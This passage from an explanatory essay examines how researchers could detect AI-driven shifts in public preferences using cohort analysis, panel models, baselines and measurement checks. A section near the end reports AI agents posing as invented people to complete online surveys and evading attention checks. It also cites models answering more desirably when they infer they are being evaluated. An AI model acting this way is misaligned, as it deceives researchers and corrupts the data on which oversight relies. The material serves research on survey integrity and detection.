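Some people drop out of panels, and being interviewed can affect those who stay. Kiley and Vaisey note that people may form a firmer opinion because someone asked for one, or repeat an old answer to seem consistent. Panels also age. If researchers recruit adults in 2020 and never add anyone, the youngest member in 2030 will be 28, and nobody in the panel will have been a child when ChatGPT came out.

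### Age, period and cohort

Suppose young adults in 2035 care less about privacy than older people do. They may come to care more as they grow older, which would be an age effect. Growing up with chatbots may have changed their generation's attitudes for the long term, which would be a cohort effect. If people of every age care less than they did in 2025, there may also be a period effect, in which conditions at the time influence everyone.

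Researchers can't fully separate these three effects using survey data alone, because a person's age always equals the year minus her birth year. Suppose each effect follows a straight line:

support = *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year.

We can add any number to *a* and *c* and subtract it from *p* without changing any prediction, so the data determine only two sums. Following one generation for a year gives *a* + *p*, because its members also get a year older. Comparing this year's 30-year-olds with last year's gives *p* + *c*.

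If support rises by 0.3 points a year within each generation, and each year's 30-year-olds are 0.5 points more supportive than the last, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Age (*a*) | Period (*p*) | Cohort (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing older has no effect | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The times have no effect | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generations do not differ | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Researchers need an assumption from outside the data to separate the effects of age, generation and survey year. Interviewing more people wouldn't help, and neither would a panel, because its members also age by one year every year.

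In *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, Fosse and Winship (2019) propose making that assumption as weak as possible. Instead of fixing one effect at an exact value, researchers limit its size, direction or shape and see what range of answers remains. In the example, if we assume only that growing older doesn't make people more supportive, then *a* is zero or less and *p* must be at least 0.3. If we also assume that later generations are no less supportive than earlier ones, *p* can't exceed 0.5. The period effect is then between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year, and readers can see which assumptions set each limit.

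Fosse and Winship also point out that the problem affects only the slopes of the three lines, so researchers can still detect bends in them. If support had risen steadily within every generation and then started rising twice as fast in 2023, that would be evidence of a new period effect, though inflation or a war could have caused it as easily as chatbots. A slow drift that began gradually would produce a much fainter bend.

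*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* also recommends measuring the causes that age, year and birth year stand in for. For preference drift, that means recording how much AI each person uses.

### Splitting a trend into replacement and change

A simpler calculation can show how much of a trend comes from younger generations replacing older ones. It divides people by birth year, for example into those born before 1975 and those born in 1975 or later, so nobody moves between groups. These figures are invented.

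| | Share of adults at start | Support at start | Share ten years later | Support ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older generation** | 40% | 30% | 25% | 32% |
| **Younger generation** | 60% | 60% | 75% | 61% |

Overall support starts at 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 60, or 48%, and ends at 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 61, or 53.75%. To divide the rise of 5.75 points, researchers multiply each generation's change in share by its average support over the two dates, and its change in support by its average share:

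cohort replacement = (−0.15 × 31) + (0.15 × 60.5) ≈ 4.4 points,

change within generations = (0.325 × 2) + (0.675 × 1) ≈ 1.3 points.

We use averages to avoid choosing arbitrarily between starting and final values. Replacement would account for 4.5 points if we used starting support and final shares instead, and 4.35 points if we used final support and starting shares.

About 4.4 points therefore come from cohort replacement and 1.3 from people changing their views, if each generation consists of the same people throughout. That is doubtful for the younger generation, which grew partly because new adults joined it. If newcomers made up a fifth of the group and 65% of them were in favour, its average would rise from 60% to 61% even if nobody else changed. Using narrower bands of birth years reduces this problem, and a panel avoids it by following the same individuals.

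The calculation doesn't explain why the younger generation was 30 points more supportive to begin with. If feeds or schools caused that gap, the calculation would count their influence as cohort replacement.

### Whether adults change for good

If adults rarely changed, population-level drift would come mainly from cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey tested whether adults rarely change, using 183 GSS questions about attitudes and behaviour. The GSS interviewed three panels of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times at intervals of about two years.

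The test compares two ideas about what happens when someone gives a new answer. In the active updating model, the change lasts, so her latest answer is the best guide to her next one. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed position and her answers vary around it, so an answer from four years ago is as good a guide as one from two years ago. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

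Here β measures how predictable people's answers are. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers count equally and people's views look settled. The closer φ gets to 1, the stronger the evidence that some changes last.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview than in the first. If all of them had settled positions, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

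That count is probably too low. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. The true figure may therefore be nearer 1.6%. This is still small for two years, but if all the lasting changes went in the same direction and continued at that rate, support would move by about eight points in a decade.

This question showed more lasting change than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items, about 40%. On most of the others, they estimated that less than 1% of people had changed lastingly, and no estimate was above 5%.

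The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana also rose over those years, but the panel data suggest this was mostly due to cohort replacement. Changes also lasted longer when something external sustained them, such as a new church, a party registration or a gun in the house. A habit of using a chatbot could plausibly sustain changes in the same way.

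### Objections to the settled view

This test is poor at detecting the kind of drift AI might cause. Suppose four people answer 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first wave, and a chatbot then permanently raises each person's answer by one point. Once the model adds a constant, the first-wave answers predict the third-wave answers as well as the second-wave answers do, so the test would classify all four as settled. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the constant absorbs a shift that affects everyone alike.

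Vaisey and Kiley (2021) partly closed this gap with a second method, described in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases, and compared models with and without changes in the average answer. Models of settled dispositions fitted best in 71% of cases and models of active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. A stricter model, in which neither people nor averages changed over the four years, fitted 83.4% of cases acceptably, though an acceptable fit can still hide a small shift.

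Four years may also be too short to detect change. In a German follow-up, *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (2021), Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues left only three months between interviews, which they recognise made change less likely. In the main reply to Kiley and Vaisey, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch used much longer panels from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades. A model that gave each person their own upward or downward trend fitted best for 297 of 428 measures, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112.

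The two sides disagree less about the size of the changes. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that people in Lersch's data changed by an average of only about 0.07 SD over ten years. They argue that researchers should measure how much adults change rather than ask whether they do, since a large enough study will nearly always find that some do. Across 609 items from seven surveys, they found that lasting change during the panels was common but mostly small compared with the differences that already existed between people.

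This evidence suggests that rapid drift among adults is unusual. The illustrative drift of 0.05 SD a year used earlier is about seven times as fast as the average change in Lersch's data. But these panels mostly cover the years before chatbots, and Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can still change if circumstances do.

### If AI mainly affects the young

Kiley and Vaisey found some signs that younger adults have less settled views. Of the 108 items with evidence of lasting change, 22 showed a clear difference by age, and on most of those the change was concentrated among the young. For political ideology and trust in other people, they found no evidence of lasting change after age 30. On questions about gender, family and race, most people seemed to have settled views by 18, the youngest age the GSS interviews.

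AI might therefore have its largest effect on people who are too young for most surveys of adults. Similarly, in Italy, early access to Berlusconi's television had a much larger effect on people who were under ten when it arrived.

Suppose growing up with chatbots shifts preferences by 0.3 SD, and chatbots have no effect on anyone who was already an adult. If new adults replace 2% of the adult population each year, the national average would move by 0.006 SD in the first year and 0.06 SD in ten. Detecting that ten-year shift would take about 4,400 people in each of two surveys. Comparing adults under 28 with adults of the same age a decade earlier would reveal the full 0.3 SD shift, and would take about 175 young adults in each survey.

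After several decades, nearly all of the shift would appear as cohort replacement. A panel survey of adults would show that hardly anyone had changed, and researchers might wrongly conclude that AI had played no part. A difference between generations wouldn't prove an AI effect either, because young people also grew up with different schools, wages and housing costs.

Panels that start in the early teens would help, especially if they recorded when each child began using AI. Some surveys reach this age group. Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 and found that their use of generative AI had hardly changed in a year, but the full report, *The AI Paradox* (2026), describes declining optimism and growing concern. The survey's questions are mostly about AI itself and would not show whether AI had changed what young people want from work or family.

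### Why AI users differ from non-users

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a misleading way to measure its effect on preferences, because the two groups differed before any of them had used it. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a panel of 12,224 Americans twice over a year. Men, younger people, graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to use language models. So were people who leaned Democratic or were more open to new experiences. Many of these gaps seemed to be widening, so the comparison may become more misleading over time.

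*The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup's panel of workers, reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. If the parties had equal numbers of workers, Democrats would make up 55% of frequent users and 48% of everyone else. The gap in AI use disappears in models that control for characteristics such as education, which suggests that it reflects who holds which jobs. Without those controls, the higher share of Democrats among frequent users could be mistaken for evidence that AI makes people more Democratic.

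Statistical controls adjust only for characteristics that researchers have measured, and they can't establish which change came first. For example, people who decide to put their careers first may start using a chatbot to apply for jobs. A survey would then find that chatbot users are more ambitious, even though the ambition led to the chatbot use.

### What panel models can fix

Panels allow better comparisons, because researchers can compare each person with herself. In its simplest form, a fixed-effects model estimates *b* in

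change in preference = *b* × change in AI use + change common to everyone + chance.

The calculation removes the influence of anything that stays the same about a person, such as her upbringing or usual openness to new things, but not the influence of changes such as a new job. If a new job leads her both to use AI more and to value her free time more, the estimated effect of AI will wrongly include the second change. The change in preference may also have come first and caused the change in AI use.

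The model can also give a wrong estimate if users and non-users were already changing at different rates. Edelmann and colleagues found less lasting change among American college graduates than among other people, and graduates are more likely to use AI. If AI users' preferences then change less than non-users', researchers could mistake a long-standing difference for a stabilising effect of AI. Spillovers can also hide an effect. If chatbots shift the preferences of users and non-users equally, the whole effect becomes part of the change common to everyone, and *b* is zero.

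Cross-lagged models address the order of events. They estimate two equations together:

preference now = *a* × earlier preference + *b* × earlier AI use,

AI use now = *c* × earlier AI use + *d* × earlier preference.

If AI use changes preferences, *b* should differ from zero, and if preferences lead people to use AI, *d* should differ from zero. However, a cross-lagged model can produce a nonzero estimate of an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose ambitious people always use AI more, but AI has no influence on ambition. A single survey answer measures ambition imperfectly, so a person's AI use helps predict her next answer even after accounting for her previous one. If half the variation in both measures reflects lasting ambition and the other half is noise, then among people who gave the same previous answer, those whose AI use is 1 SD higher will appear to gain 0.33 SD more in ambition by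 the next survey.

*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (2026) discusses the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, a version meant to solve this problem. The model estimates each person's usual AI use and usual preference, then tests whether using more AI than usual predicts a later departure from that person's usual preference. In the example, it should correctly find no effect. It needs at least three waves and a fairly large sample. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of 24 people talking with an AI, used fixed effects instead because its sample was too small for the fuller model.

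Even this version can't control for a cause that changes over time. If someone loses her job in March, starts confiding in a chatbot in April and wants security above all by June, her chatbot use will predict her new priorities without having caused them. Annual interviews can also easily miss an effect that appears within a week and fades within a month.

### Panels that follow chatbot users

The closest existing research concerns loneliness. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly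 predict later connection. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. If the apparent direction of cause depends on the choice of questionnaire, results about vaguer outcomes, such as ambition or values, may be at least as fragile.

Other studies leave the direction of causation just as uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice, but its main analysis relates well-being to chatbot use within the second survey. As a check, the researchers simulated chatbot use between the surveys by mixing people's first and second answers, and the link to lower well-being remained. Since the simulated values are built partly from the second answers, they can't show that chatbot use came first. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational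 college students* used three surveys, and its researchers describe their results as predictive associations, not causal effects.

Researchers now repeat questions about AI in several panels and survey series. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* belongs to a German series that uses IDs to link each person's answers. In Slovenia, the University of Ljubljana's Center for Social Informatics (2026) draws its samples from a standing online panel. It found that the share of adult internet users who use generative AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 80% in May 2026, and that concern about AI also grew.

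*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring a preference. It compared Swiss surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that the share of answers calling the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. This is a sizeable shift in what the public wants from AI, but the surveys don't show that chatbot use caused it. People may have reacted to news about AI or to worries about their jobs. In the randomised 28-day trial analysed by Shi and colleagues, talking with ChatGPT about personal matters made people more willing to choose AI, though for confiding in rather than for making decisions about them.

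No panel survey appears to have credibly linked AI use to a change in people's wider preferences. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment and argues that the effect of ordinary chatbot use on political attitudes has not yet been adequately tested over the long term. The trial would recruit 600 to 900 people. With 300 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 SD or larger before adjusting for participants' earlier answers, so it would probably miss a slow drift.

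Researchers could get better evidence from existing panels by studying changes that panel members did not choose. If a panel already records which chatbot each person uses, researchers could use it for the comparison suggested earlier, between users of an updated chatbot and users of a rival. They should group people by the chatbot they used before the update, because some will switch in response. The same approach could work for feeds. If a panel recorded who used Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022, researchers could follow those people afterwards, including the ones who left.

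## Choosing and protecting a baseline

Suppose a repeated survey asks a country's adults whether they want a legal right to have a human official review any decision that software makes about them. Support is 70% in 2016 and 2019, 64% in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and 48% in 2030. How much of the fall counts as drift depends on the baseline, and in this invented example four reasonable choices can give very different answers.

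| Baseline | Support it implies for 2030 | Apparent drift |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences before exposure | 64% | −16 points |
| Earlier trend, continued | 56% | −8 points |
| A less-exposed group | 53% | −5 points |
| People's considered judgement | 57% | −9 points |

### Four baselines for one attitude

The simplest method is to subtract the 2022 figure from the 2030 figure. This assumes that support would have stayed at 64% without chatbots, which is doubtful for an attitude that was already changing. New adults will also have replaced some older ones, though a cohort decomposition can estimate how much this contributed to the change. Most people had used recommender feeds for years by 2022, so that year can serve as a baseline for chatbots but not for feeds. If nobody asked the question in 2022, researchers can't fill the gap by asking people what they used to think, because people tend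 to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

Continuing the earlier trend allows for change that was already under way. Support fell by an average of one point a year between 2016 and 2022, so continuing that trend gives 56% in 2030. But the whole fall came after 2019, so a researcher who starts the trend in 2019 will project a fall of two points a year, arrive at 48% and find no drift. If each early survey had 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone would also make the 56% projection uncertain by about eight points in either direction.

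Suppose that in a few towns where hardly anyone uses chatbots, support also started at 64% but fell only to 53%. Comparing the country with these towns gives a difference-in-differences estimate, which assumes parallel trends, meaning that support would have changed by the same amount in both without chatbots. That assumption may fail because the towns may differ from the country in age or in how much people trust officials. If chatbots' influence also reached the towns through national news, the estimate would understate the drift.

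To measure considered judgement, researchers could invite a random sample to spend a weekend hearing evidence and arguments from both sides. If support in this group rises from 48% to 57%, the nine-point gap isn't by itself evidence of drift. A similar weekend in 2022 might have raised support from 64% to 73%. Reflection would then add nine points in both years, but considered support would have fallen by 16 points. The result may also depend on who wrote the briefing papers and who talked most in the discussions.

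The less-exposed group is usually the best of the four baselines for estimating the effect of AI, because its members lived through the same years as the more-exposed group. Once nearly everyone is exposed, researchers can fall back on the earlier trend, provided they choose the starting year before they see the result. Considered judgement is more useful for deciding whether people would welcome a change than for measuring what caused it.

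### Answers change without any AI

In all of these comparisons, noise can look like change, because people often answer the same question differently on different days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

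Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which side of the screen each patient appeared on, to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed data from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

In a study that did not expose anyone to AI, between 6% and 20% of answers to a repeated choice differed, on average, from the person's usual answer. People were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. If everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, any two of a person's answers will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). So if a third of chatbot users change their answer to a hard moral question between surveys, that may be normal.

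Some of the change was more systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which explanation is right by looking at choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

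Noise can also move an average. Suppose 90% of people support a policy, but people mistakenly choose the opposite answer one time in ten. A survey will find 82% support. If these mistakes become twice as common, perhaps because more people answer on their phones while watching television, measured support will fall to 74% without anyone changing their mind.

### Why three surveys are better than two

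Researchers can't separate noise from lasting change with two surveys, but they can with three. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Stability is the correlation between people's real positions in one survey and in the next. The correlation between neighbouring surveys equals reliability × stability. Between the first and third surveys, real positions have had twice as long to change, so stability counts twice while reliability still counts once. This gives

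reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃,

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second surveys, and so on.

Suppose the same people answer three surveys, and neighbouring surveys correlate at 0.6. If the first and third also correlate at 0.6, reliability is 0.6 and stability is 1, so people's answers vary while their underlying positions stay the same. If the first and third correlate at only 0.45, reliability is 0.8 and stability is 0.75, so some people's underlying positions have changed. The first two surveys alone can't distinguish these cases.

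The calculation assumes that noise is equally large in every survey and that people don't remember and repeat their earlier answers. Correlations don't change when everyone shifts by the same amount, so researchers also have to compare the averages. As a check, they can repeat a few questions within one session, as in the kidney study. If people contradict themselves 12% of the time within a session and 15% of the time a year apart, most of the apparent change over the year is noise.

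### Keeping the measure the same

Even if researchers keep a question's wording fixed, its meaning may change. In 2016, respondents may have taken "a decision made by software" to mean a calculator applying a rule, but by 2030 they may think of a system they can argue with. If researchers have to update the wording, they can ask a random half of respondents the old version and the other half the new version in the same year. If support is 48% with the old wording and 52% with the new, they can subtract four points from later results to continue the series.

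Where several questions measure one attitude, researchers can test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the attitude in the same way every time. A common model is

answer = starting level + weight × attitude + noise.

Averages can be compared between years only if the weights and the starting levels both stay the same. Suppose a scale measures people's desire for company by averaging answers to four questions, each scored from 1 to 5, and one question asks how much they enjoy "talking things over with someone". If people begin to count chatbots as "someone", their answers to that question might rise by 0.8 while the other three stay level. This would raise the scale's average by 0.2 even though nobody wants more company. The test can detect this change because only one question's answers moved, but it can't detect a change in meaning that affects all four equally.

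Mitchell and colleagues recommend using validated questionnaires, including ones for basic values and well-being, to follow chatbot users over time. They warn that software that infers such traits from a person's writing gives only weak approximations that may not hold in other contexts. This could be a bigger problem in research on drift, since chatbots seem to have changed which words people use, and a change in vocabulary might be misread as a change in values.

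Researchers should also include comparison outcomes that AI should not affect, such as whether someone had a pet as a child. If the share of people born in the 1980s who say they did falls from 60% to 52% between surveys, different kinds of people are probably answering. A trivial preference, such as for a window seat over an aisle seat, can reveal whether respondents have become more careless. These questions are useful only if they are subject to the same errors as the main outcome.

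Researchers need to measure exposure as carefully as preferences. In the trial that blocked AI assistants, reported use changed much more than recorded use. If half the variation in reported use is random error, the estimated relationship between AI use and a preference will be about half its true size. Errors related to the preference are worse, and they may arise because people who approve of AI remember using it more. Logs avoid both problems, and recording only minutes and broad topics is less intrusive than keeping full transcripts. Researchers also need to know what the chatbot was telling people, which is why Metaxa and Engler want archives of its answers.

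Finally, researchers should decide in advance how large and lasting a shift must be to count as drift. A team might require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie beyond 0.05 SD, and the shift to remain a year later. It could report no meaningful drift if the whole interval lay within 0.05 SD of zero, and call any other result inconclusive. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and no adjustment for earlier answers, the interval extends about 0.09 SD on either side of the estimate. That is too wide to fit within 0.05 SD of zero, so the study could never show that there was no meaningful drift. By setting the threshold in advance, the team would discover this before spending any money.

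### Whether people would still object

Much of the concern about drift is that people might stop wanting to correct their institutions. Questions about parties and taxes would not measure this. It would be more informative to ask whether people want a particular decision reversed, whether they would complain or protest about it, and whether they support outside oversight of AI.

Some long-running surveys already cover protest. The World Values Survey asks whether people have signed a petition or joined a peaceful demonstration, might do so, or never would. The European Social Survey asks whether they have done either in the past year. Willingness is the better measure here because how often people protest depends on how much there is to protest about. Questions about oversight have a shorter history. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they worry more that the government will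 go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and the Swiss surveys described earlier asked whether the use of AI was acceptable at all.

The wish to reverse a decision is harder to track, because the decisions in the news change every year. Researchers could present the same invented case in every survey, in which software refuses a woman's application for housing benefit and gives plausible reasons. They would ask respondents whether the refusal should stand, whether an official should review it, and whether they would complain in her place. Since the case never changes, a fall in demands for review can't be due to a better decision. It could still be due to people believing that such software has become more accurate, so the survey should also ask how often they think it makes mistakes.

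Behaviour would be stronger evidence than answers about an imaginary case. Researchers could let an automated rule decide each participant's bonus, then offer to have a person check the result for 20 cents. If fewer participants paid for the check over the years, while the rule and the sums stayed the same, people might be losing interest in human review.

### When AI answers the survey

Language models wrote hardly any of the answers in a survey from 2021, an advantage that later surveys lack. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in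 seven national polls, each with about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US election campaign.

The paper shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did.

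| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

These figures are rough, since each platform supplied between 76 and 205 respondents. People who paste in text can also fail the tests, so a failure doesn't prove that an agent took the survey. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that more sophisticated agents escaped detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the tests. One agent built with full knowledge of them escaped, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

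A study that Prolific funded found much less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which probably explains part of the difference. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector. Both studies found that MTurk was by far the worst of the platforms they tested.

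Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent which can finish one survey may still be unable to keep an account on a well-run panel for months without being detected. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Surveys with an open link lack that protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that went from 32 responses after three weeks to 2,334 in the fourth week. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

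Even a low rate of contamination matters when researchers are looking for small changes:

error in the average = share of AI respondents × gap between AI and human answers.

If 5% of respondents are AI agents whose answers lie 1 SD from the human average, the survey average will be off by 0.05 SD, as much as a year of the illustrative drift used earlier. Such answers are rare in the early surveys and more common in the later ones, so the error will look like change over time.

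Questions about AI may be especially vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Model updates could also make a population seem to become kinder or more tolerant with each new release. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites research in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they inferred that they were being evaluated, with a stronger bias in more recent models.

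### People who get help with their answers

Far more respondents seem to get help from AI than have it complete the whole survey. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which up to 24% used it even though researchers had asked them not to. In the paper's own pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though they may not all have used AI.

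These answers are difficult to interpret in research on drift. If a respondent asks a chatbot what to think about human review and ticks the box it suggests, her answer might be contamination, or it might be her real opinion from then on. Researchers could ask her the same question a month later in a supervised interview. If she gives the same answer without help, the chatbot has probably influenced her opinion as well as her original answer.

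All the remedies have drawbacks. Asking people not to use AI reduces its use somewhat, as does blocking copy and paste. Spoken or filmed answers are harder to fake, but they intrude on privacy. Instructions in invisible text can trap an agent that reads the whole page, until agents learn to ignore them. Westwood warns that harder puzzles could exclude people with less education and people answering in a second language. He suggests returning to methods such as drawing a sample from postal addresses, where deploying a bot for a single survey isn't feasible. That makes fraud by agents unlikely, but respondents who answer online can still ask a chatbot for help.

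In long-running studies, better filters for AI responses can also create a false change. If AI agents shifted the 2026 average by 0.05 SD and a new filter removes them in 2028, the average will move back by 0.05 SD. Researchers should keep the unfiltered data so they can apply the same filter to every year. A small in-person sample in each survey would also show whether online answers are moving away from what people say face to face.

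### When change counts as harm

A real and lasting shift may still be harmless, since learning also changes preferences. Support for human review might fall because people discover that software makes fewer mistakes than overworked officials. It might also fall because their feeds rarely show people whom software wrongly rejected, or because they are used to software and no longer think to ask for a person.

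One view is that reflection makes a change legitimate. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system should follow changes in people's moral preferences that come from more experience and thought, and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Under a more demanding version, a change is legitimate if the person would endorse it after learning all the relevant facts, including how it came about. This lets the people concerned decide, instead of the researchers. To test for this endorsement, researchers could tell a random half of participants that their chatbot had described officials' mistakes far more often than software's, and see whether they return to their earlier view.

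Critics object that people reflect using the preferences they already have. Someone who has come to value convenience above everything will judge the loss of human review by how convenient it is, and approve. Philosophers also describe adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't get. After ten failed requests to speak to an official, a man may sincerely stop wanting to speak to one. Reflection also seems too strict a test, because people come to love a city or a kind of music without deliberating, and few would call that illegitimate. A person may now even reflect with the help of the same chatbot that changed her mind.

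An alternative is to judge how the change happened, by asking whether the influence was open and easy to avoid and whether the information was accurate. Researchers can check some of this with audits and exposure logs, without relying on the judgement of people whose preferences have changed. But honest, open persuasion by one widely used chatbot could still leave a country with hardly anyone to argue for the other side, even if each person had good reasons for changing her mind.

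Reflection seems more useful for identifying harm than for ruling it out. If people reject their new preference once they learn where it came from, that is good evidence that they did not want the change. If they stand by it, the critics' objections still apply. The content of the preference also matters. A country's taste in music can easily change again, but if its people no longer want anyone to check automated decisions, they will find fewer of the mistakes that might persuade them to reconsider.
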